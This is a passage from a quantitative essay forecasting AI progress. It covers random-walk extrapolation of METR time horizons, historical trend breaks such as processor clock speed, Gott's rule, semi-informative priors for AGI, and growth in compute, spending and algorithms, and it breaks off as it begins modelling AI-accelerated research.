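| 20 | 11 | 4.0 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead, but twenty years ahead the error ranges from 4-fold to 11-fold depending on that length. The two terms in the formula are equal when $\tau = m$, meaning the forecast reaches as far into the future as the record reaches into the past. Up to that point, most of the error comes from new shocks, which partly cancel out, while beyond it most comes from having the wrong slope, which never cancels out. The short record is even worse than the table shows, because the forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from it. Measured against the estimated $K$, the expected squared error is higher by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for five years of data and 1.07 for thirty.

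Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using only five yearly changes for each forecast, which allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. This makes the typical error about 40% larger. After correcting for these runs, and using 33 years of solar prices, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction, the formula gives about 1%.

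Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, as we'd expect if each technology's drift stays roughly constant. Hilton's advice to forecast one year ahead from the last year's trend makes sense only if the drift changes so often that older data makes forecasts worse.

### What the formula gives for AI

METR's time horizons can be treated the same way. From GPT-4 through o1 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, they grew 180-fold in 2.9 years, doubling about every 141 days. Deviations from that average over the three steps between these models imply a volatility of about 0.7, so a typical year's shock would double or halve the horizon relative to the trend. This volatility is high, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, and DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving in their collection, has a volatility of 0.83.

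| 50% horizon | Forecast date | Typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | July 2027 | 7 months |
| One working year | December 2028 | 11 months |
| 125 working years | August 2031 | 19 months |

About one forecast in three would miss by more than the typical error. For 125 working years, a 95% interval would extend about three years on either side, compared with 14 months for the straight-line forecast in the reanalysis that fitted four curves to METR's data. The intervals differ mainly because the reanalysis treats departures from the line as temporary.

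The volatility estimate is based on only three changes, so the true value could easily be half or double the estimate. Some of the estimated volatility is also METR's measurement noise, which doesn't accumulate from year to year. More importantly, the doubling time fell from about 6 months to 4 and then 3. Under the random walk model, that decline is due to chance. If it was instead a lasting acceleration, as Epoch AI's analysis suggests, the drift has changed and the formula no longer applies.

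### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the drift and volatility never change. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. They didn't model these breaks, but their data included several, so the errors they measured reflect the effects. They think breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Their choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs roughly doubled or tripled. A forecaster in 1965 couldn't have known to leave it out. Expert judgement did no better here, as forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be a little slower than forecasts made more than 11 years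 ahead had predicted.

They also had a fairly stable unit, which AI forecasters lack. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 2010 as in 1980, though some of their other products, such as television sets, improved a lot.

### Trends that lasted and trends that broke

The growth in transistor counts is the best-known trend that lasted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals. This was an easy test, though, because it used 44 years of data to forecast only four years ahead.

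*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows a chart by A.E. Hoekstra in which new solar installations kept growing year after year, while official projections repeatedly had them levelling off. In a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, reported in the 2024 review, both expert judgement and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws tended to predict smaller cost reductions than happened. The failed plateau forecast for AI in early 2026 was a similar error.

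Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, is an instructive case of a trend that broke. In *The Future of Microprocessors* (December 1996), Albert Yu, the head of Intel's microprocessor business, predicted that by 2006 chips would go from 6 million transistors to 350 million and from 200 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. He had reason to be confident. In 1989 he and his colleagues had predicted 8 million transistors and 150 megahertz for 1996, which was slightly too high for transistors and too low for speed.

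Clock speed stayed above his forecast for six years. AnandTech reports that Intel reached 3.06 gigahertz in November 2002, doubling the speed of its latest design within two years. Over the next two and a half years, the speed rose by only 25%. In October 2004, Intel had reportedly abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Ten years later, a new Intel chip had a base speed of 4.0 gigahertz, only marginally faster than the best chip of 2004, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling*.

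A forecaster who extended the six years of growth since Yu's article in November 2002 would have predicted about 640 gigahertz for June 2014. Using the volatility of transistor costs, the random-walk formula puts the lower end of the 95% interval at about 40 gigahertz, ten times the actual speed. The formula allows for random shocks and error in the estimated slope, but not for an end to the growth.

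The cause was that, by the early 2000s, the thinnest parts of a transistor were only five or six layers of atoms thick and leaked current even when the transistor was switched off. Earlier, smaller transistors had been faster and had worked at lower voltages, which kept the heat under control. "Classical scaling is dead," said IBM's Bernard Meyerson in a press report summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to put several slower processors side by side.

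A careful forecaster in 1996 could have given a plateau a real chance, but could hardly have predicted when it would come. Yu listed power as a barrier that year and wrote that getting voltages far below 1 volt would take breakthroughs. But he also listed wiring, testing and the difficulty of coordinating huge design teams, and he didn't single out power as the barrier that would stop the trend. Power had also looked like a limit before. In slides for engineers, Naffziger (2006) shows that the industry had twice got past it by changing to a different kind of transistor, but that no such replacement had appeared this time.

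The trend in aircraft speed records broke twice, first speeding up and then stopping. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, added 19 years' worth of progress at once. The record then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour each year, so anyone extrapolating in 1955 would have been much too cautious. It has stood at about 2,200 miles per hour since 1976. Had it continued to rise at the faster rate, it would now be above 8,000.

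*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the second break was predictable from its causes. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of engine, and an economist could have seen that no country had a reason to pay for the next type. This is easier to say in hindsight, but both questions could have been investigated at the time. The past speeds alone gave no hint of either break.

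The clock-speed case is a reason to ask whether the measure of AI progress being forecast could stall while related ones continue. Yu's two forecasts came from the same industry and article, but a forecaster who treated both as "progress in chips" would have missed the difference between them. Similarly, a limit on computing power might not slow every kind of AI progress equally.

### Gott's rule

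When nobody understands what causes a trend, its age might still be a clue to how long it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed a rule for this. He assumed that there is nothing special about the moment when we observe something, so we are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime.

Suppose it has lasted for time $t$ so far and will last for time $T$ in all. The fraction already over, $t/T$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For it to last at least $k$ times its present age again, $T$ has to be at least $(1+k)t$, so that fraction can be no more than $1/(1+k)$. The chance is therefore

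$$P(\text{lasts at least } kt \text{ longer}) = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If we observe something at a random point in its lifetime, the chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has is one half, and the chance that it will last at least nine times as long again is one tenth. With 95% probability, its remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) applies this range to the human species and derives a total lifetime of 0.2 to 8 million years.

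Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day he published it. His *Space Longevity* reports that the 95% range had held for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. This is good evidence for leaders, since the publication date had nothing to do with how long any of them had been in office. The rule may be less reliable for AI progress, because people ask how long that progress will last because it has been so fast lately, so now may well be a special moment.

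*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* disputes Gott's claim that his rule works for almost anything. Before we know something's age, we might well be equally likely to observe it at any point in its lifetime, but once we know it is 7 years old, how much longer we should expect it to last depends on which lifetimes were plausible beforehand. Gott's formula follows if the prior probability of a lifetime $T$ is proportional to $1/T$, which makes a lifetime of 1 to 10 years as likely as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. Forecasters who know more than that about how long technologies last should get a different answer.

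*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the rule, which it calls Lindy's law, to AI. It dates the trend from 2019, when developers began rapidly increasing the size of models, though other start dates are just as reasonable. A 2019 start makes the trend 7 years old, so the rule predicts that it will last a median of 7 more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting 2 more years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
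|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the founding of AI as a field | 70 years | 97% | 88% |
| 2019, the rapid growth of language models | 7 years | 78% | 41% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

At 131 days per doubling, the horizon reaches one working year in about two years. The chance that the trend lasts until then is 50% to 97%, depending on when it is taken to have started, which the rule doesn't specify. The essay measures a trend's age from its last change of shape. If Epoch AI is right that progress sped up with reasoning models, the last change was in 2024, and the chance of another within two years is 50% rather than 22%. The rule covers breaks in either direction, so the next change could be another acceleration.

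The assumption that every moment is equally likely is doubtful too. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the number of people thinking about a subject may grow exponentially. Half of them would then live during the last doubling before the end, so a person chosen at random should expect the end to be near. Applying the same kind of reasoning to people instead of years therefore gives a much shorter forecast.

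### Estimating AGI from the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, used elapsed time to estimate when AGI will arrive. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and were told each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

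In the simplest version, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let $f$ be the chance we would have given to the first year. After $n$ failed years, the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

Laplace's rule of succession corresponds to $f = 1/2$. Davidson rejects that value because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. He prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

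Multiplying the chances of failure for the next $y$ years gives a simple result, since most of the terms cancel:

$$P(\text{no AGI for } y \text{ more years}) = \frac{1/f + n - 1}{1/f + n - 1 + y}$$

This is Gott's rule applied to the absence of AGI, with $1/f - 1$ imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. With $f = 1/300$, 299 imaginary years are added to the 70 since 1956, for a total of 369. The next table updates Davidson's calculation to the end of 2026, assuming that no existing system meets his definition of AGI.

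| First-year chance $f$ | Chance in 2027, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If $f$ is small, the start date matters much less here than under Gott's rule, because the sum includes hundreds of imaginary years and 44 real ones make little difference. (Davidson includes 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then.) Only a very early start changes the result much. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cut Davidson's own 2021 estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. Weighting each year by how much technological progress it contained raised the estimate to 3.1%.

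The choice of $f$ matters far more, and it depends on which past achievements resemble AGI. Davidson considered eleven technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had deliberately pursued, with a median of 75 years to success. These gave him values between a lower limit of 1/3000 and an optimistic 1/50. The rate at which mathematicians settle well-known conjectures suggests about 1/170. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that $f$ should be below about 1/130. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and his list of eleven leaves out fields that failed.

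The forecaster must also choose what counts as a trial. If each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research is a trial, Davidson's 2021 central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 doubles from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the largest training compute is a trial, the estimate rises to 15%, partly because he gives more weight to the later start date. Research and computing power were both growing quickly, so these versions give many more trials per year. But they require a forecast of that growth, so they depend on trend extrapolation again. After weighing all the versions, Davidson settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

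A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* on LessWrong objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, and called the approach useless. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but replies that the results depend on the inputs rather than on this simplification. In models where researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chance of building AGI starts much lower but comes within a factor of two of the chance in his model after a few decades.

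A more serious weakness, which he lists himself, is that the method ignores all evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Now it makes them too low. With $f = 1/300$ and a 1956 start, the chance of AGI within ten years was 2.7% in 2020 and is 2.6% in 2026. It fell because the calculation takes in only six more years of failure, although the leading models went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra in those years.

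Duration arguments can also conflict with each other. Gott's rule gives the AI trend that began in 2019 a 62% chance of lasting until March 2031. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would by then reach 125 working years, one candidate threshold for the full automation of coding. The same rule gives the absence of AGI since 1956 a 94% chance of lasting until then. Together, these imply at least a 56% chance that in 2031 AI can do all coding but is still not AGI. That could happen, but the estimate is based only on two start dates and a guess at the threshold. A forecaster who knows how much of the recent progress came from spending that can't keep growing, or which abilities the systems still lack, has better evidence than either date.

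## The computing power, money and algorithms behind the trend

Developers have improved AI largely by increasing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They have also found algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result, and they let models use more computing power on each answer. How long this can last depends partly on money, because the amount of computing power developers buy has grown much faster than its price has fallen.

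### How fast each input is growing

Most of these growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, and the rest come from Epoch AI's separate analyses.

| Input | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× |
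| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 1.3–1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 2–6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | |

Training compute equals spending multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys, so their yearly growth multiples should multiply too. The product, $3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$, is within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6. Longer training runs aren't an extra factor, because spending already includes the cost of using the chips for longer. But they help explain how developers achieved fivefold growth, because with runs getting 1.4 times as long each year, the combined speed of the chips had to grow only about 3.6-fold.

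Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, that the developer has to fix both at the start of the run, and that the model is due on a set date. A run of length $d$ then achieves an amount of training proportional to

$$d\,e^{-gd}$$

which is largest when $d = 1/g$. Epoch AI used threefold yearly progress in algorithms and an older figure of 1.35-fold for chips. That gives $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$ and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's own estimate (range 6 to 14 months). Epoch expects leading runs to reach this limit around May 2027, although its range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold unless developers added chips faster.

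Chip performance per dollar improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with data from only one of those periods would get the long-run rate badly wrong. The estimates also rely on chips' specification sheets, and performance in real use can be quite different.

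Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. A threefold yearly gain means that each year developers need a third as much compute to train a model of the same ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Dividing by 1.49 to remove the effect of cheaper chips leaves a 3.4- to 6.7-fold fall due to better algorithms and anything else that affects prices, such as profit margins. That roughly matches the upper half of Epoch's range, though it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

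Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective training compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about 40% of that growth, with a range of 30% to 53% across Epoch's range for efficiency growth. A forecast based only on chips and money therefore leaves out a large and poorly measured part of the trend.

Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers a question, as they do with reasoning models. OpenAI found that its o1 model kept getting more accurate on coding problems as its thinking time increased up to 100-fold. How fast this use of computing power can grow depends partly on how many chips are available to run models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Demand can grow much faster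 for a while. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Another year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, so the growth will have to slow soon. If some of the recent progress in time horizons came from using more computing power per answer, that part may slow too.

### Three eras of training compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems since 1952. They divided this history into three eras, two of which overlap.

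| Era | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17–29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

Until 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, so budgets hardly had to rise. Growth sped up with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies began training some models with 10 to 100 times the compute usual at the time. Sevilla and colleagues chose these models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They weren't confident that these models formed a separate trend and warned that the trend's slower growth might be noise.

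Earlier studies of shorter periods had produced very different estimates. One study of 15 systems found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Another found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017.

The slower growth of the largest models didn't last. Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale trend ended at about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations in early 2022. If it had kept doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 35 times as many and the most of any training run that Epoch AI knows of. A record will always be above an average trend, but Epoch's fit to many leading language models also shows faster growth, with compute doubling every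 5.2 months since 2020. It is less clear whether this pace continued through 2026, because companies have published little about the compute behind their recent models.

### Why spending has to rise

If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute every year, spending has to grow by a factor of $5/1.49 \approx 3.4$ each year. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run today would need about $430 billion in 2031 to keep up with the trend. With a constant budget, its compute would grow about 7-fold in five years instead of 3,125-fold.

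Companies' total investment is growing more slowly than that, but even this slower growth can't continue for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Five more years at the same rate would give

$$\$725\text{ billion} \times 1.77^5 \approx \$12.6\text{ trillion}$$

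in 2031, roughly a tenth of present world output. Financial analysts expect spending to level off instead, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. ("Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest data centres.)

| Year | Four firms, growing 77% a year | Analysts' consensus for hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
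| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | |

The analysts have recently been far too cautious. Their consensus for 2026 rose by half in six months, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026), so their estimates are a poor guide to 2030. Still, a plateau somewhere between the two columns is much more likely than the $12.6 trillion.

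Even 77% annual growth in spending isn't enough to sustain the trend in training compute. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power bought each year grows only 2.6-fold, about the rate Epoch has measured for chip sales. Training compute has grown faster because leading developers have taken a rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half.

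That share can't rise for long either. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the total. For the total to quadruple each year, AI investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Even without that acceleration, it doesn't expect progress to stop, since constant spending would still add chips every year and the chips would still improve.

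### Power, chips, data and finance

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected electric power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production and then data. Such a run would use 400 times as many operations as Grok 4's. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in spring 2029, so Epoch's limit fits a slowdown late in the decade better than one in 2026 or 2027.

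The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, since newer chips do more with the same electricity. The largest site now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. That would mean doubling about every 11 months, which may be an early sign of slower growth. Gigawatt-scale sites take around two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 are probably already under construction or at least planned. But a developer could also train one model across several sites.

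The bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

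Data was the least certain of the limits Epoch identified in 2024. It matters less for analytical reasoning in mathematics and programming, where developers can train the next model on solutions that a program has confirmed. They have no similar supply of new data for judging arguments in ordinary language.

Opinions differ most about finance. The Decoder reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for further growth. In its account of a panel of cloud-company executives, The Information presents capital as the primary bottleneck. The panelists' companies need to raise money, so they have a reason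 to emphasise it.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. Investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt to build computing infrastructure for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lenders had protection from larger companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of that debt and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back.

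The deal is good evidence that a lack of financing won't stop growth in the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about 2030. The $50 billion is only about a twentieth of one year's AI investment at the 2026 rate, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited amounts of other companies' debt.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how METR's time horizons would respond. In their model, the 50% horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $A$:

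$$Y = F(AC)$$

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which require computing power $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$, is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. It can stay constant only if the fall in $A^{-\beta}$ exactly offsets the rise in $E^{\lambda}$, which requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$. In the long run, then, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power for experiments:

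$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

The last step assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, from which the researchers conclude that $F$ is a power law, $Y \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$. The growth rate of horizons is then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

If compute grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast. A slowdown in compute slows their growth both directly and by slowing the search for better algorithms.

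This result assumes that computing power, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. That rules out a surge in which AI systems improve algorithms without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The researchers tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute, though it flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and inferred most of the horizons from other tests.

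Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which its compute grows at about the past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait comes after growth slows. When the researchers allowed for the flattening, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

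The forecast dates are already too late. They assume that AI time horizons keep doubling every seven months, but METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon in early 2026 was 16 hours, 1.3 doublings short of a 40-hour working week. A seven-year delay in reaching a one-week horizon now looks very unlikely.

The speed-up that made these dates obsolete is also a problem for the model. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, so the model implies that horizons should have too. Instead, growth in both horizons and the ECI sped up with reasoning models. Either a new training method raised the return on compute, or algorithms improved for reasons other than growth in total compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder slowdown because it thought extra investment in algorithms would partly make up for limits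 on compute.

The proportional rule is still useful as a pessimistic case. The next table applies it to the 16-hour starting point of April 2026 and a doubling time of 131 days, assuming that growth in compute slows at the start of 2028. It slows either to half its present rate or to 1.49-fold a year, the rate that better chips would provide if spending stayed constant.

| 50% horizon | No slowdown | Compute growth halves | Spending stays constant |
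|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | June 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| One working year | September 2028 | Mid-2029 | January 2031 |
| 125 working years | March 2031 | Mid-2034 | Early 2041 |

A slowdown in 2028 doesn't affect the one-month forecast, but it delays the longest horizon by about three to ten years, a bigger shift than any plausible error in METR's timings of human workers would cause. Forecasts of complete automation therefore depend heavily on AI spending after 2027. If horizons grow faster than the proportional rule implies, the delays will be shorter.

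### From computing power to human-level AI

A forecaster can also estimate how much compute human-level AI requires and ask when developers will have it. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to estimate the compute needed to train it. Her lowest estimate was based on the roughly $10^{24}$ operations that a human brain performs while growing up, and her highest on the roughly $10^{41}$ that our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume a neural network with about the brain's computing power, trained the way current models are.

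She combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to get a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

One of her assumptions now looks much too cautious. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, a 4- to 8-fold saving over six years. At Epoch's rate of threefold a year, the saving since 2020 would be about 730-fold.

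Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, raised a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that the brain's resource use is a poor guide to what a machine with a completely different design would need. Experience so far supports him, at least against the lowest estimate. Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations to train as a brain performs while growing up, and it didn't match people at everything they do. The highest estimate is still useful as a rough upper limit on how much computation a search for human intelligence should take, because evolution did produce it, provided that developers could reproduce the conditions.

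The lowest and highest estimates differ by 17 powers of ten. How far apart that puts the forecast dates depends on how fast compute grows. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, developers would cross the whole gap in about 14 years. If spending stayed constant and algorithms still improved threefold a year, it would take 26 years.

Erdil defends this kind of reasoning by pointing out how poorly people have forecast AI's progress by extrapolating from its existing abilities. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Economists later described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, just before it began to write and draw.

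Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024 when he estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, assumed that 23% of that work would be profitable to automate, and applied modest cost savings to that portion. Erdil accepts the estimate as a forecast for somewhat better versions of 2024's AI, but it leaves out all the work that AI will learn to do during the decade, where he expects most of the economic gain.

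He thinks developers lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's, and he makes his own estimate of their chance of finding one by 2030. Developers have already used a total of $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations. He assumes that finding the algorithm will take more than that, up to $10^{45}$, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely to be enough. If total compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten between $10^{30}$ and $10^{45}$, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

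The 20% estimate isn't very sensitive to the compute figures. It falls to 16% if developers have used only $10^{26}$ operations so far, and to 13% if total compute grows 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. It depends much more on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, for which Erdil gives little reason beyond the lack of a better way to narrow the range. Most of the compute in his total went into training and running models rather than searching for new algorithms.

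His historical examples all come from forecasters who expected too little. People have also expected too much, as with self-driving cars, which took far longer to become common than many companies predicted in the mid-2010s. So although new abilities often appear unexpectedly, we can't tell from this when any particular one will arrive. He is more specific about the order, and expects AI to catch up sooner at scientific reasoning than at perception or movement, because evolution had much longer to give people efficient algorithms for seeing and moving than for doing science.

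## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If better AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce still better systems, forecasts that extrapolate past growth will be too cautious. This feedback could also partly make up for slower growth in computing power. METR published a study of this effect at Anthropic in November 2026. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

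### When feedback accelerates progress

Let $A$ be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed number of chips, and let $R$ be all the research effort so far. Suppose that each doubling of $R$ yields $r$ doublings of $A$:

$$A = aR^r$$

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, still on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$:

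$$\frac{dR}{dt} = cA = caR^r, \qquad \frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} = caR^{r-1}$$

The right-hand expression is the percentage growth rate of research effort. It rises as research accumulates if $r$ is greater than 1, stays constant if $r$ equals 1, and falls if $r$ is less than 1. Growth in software efficiency speeds up or slows down in the same way.

Doubling times show the size of the effect. To double $A$, researchers must multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers share the work, so it takes $2^{1/r}/2$ times as long. The next table starts from a doubling time of 7.6 months, which is equivalent to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress in algorithms.

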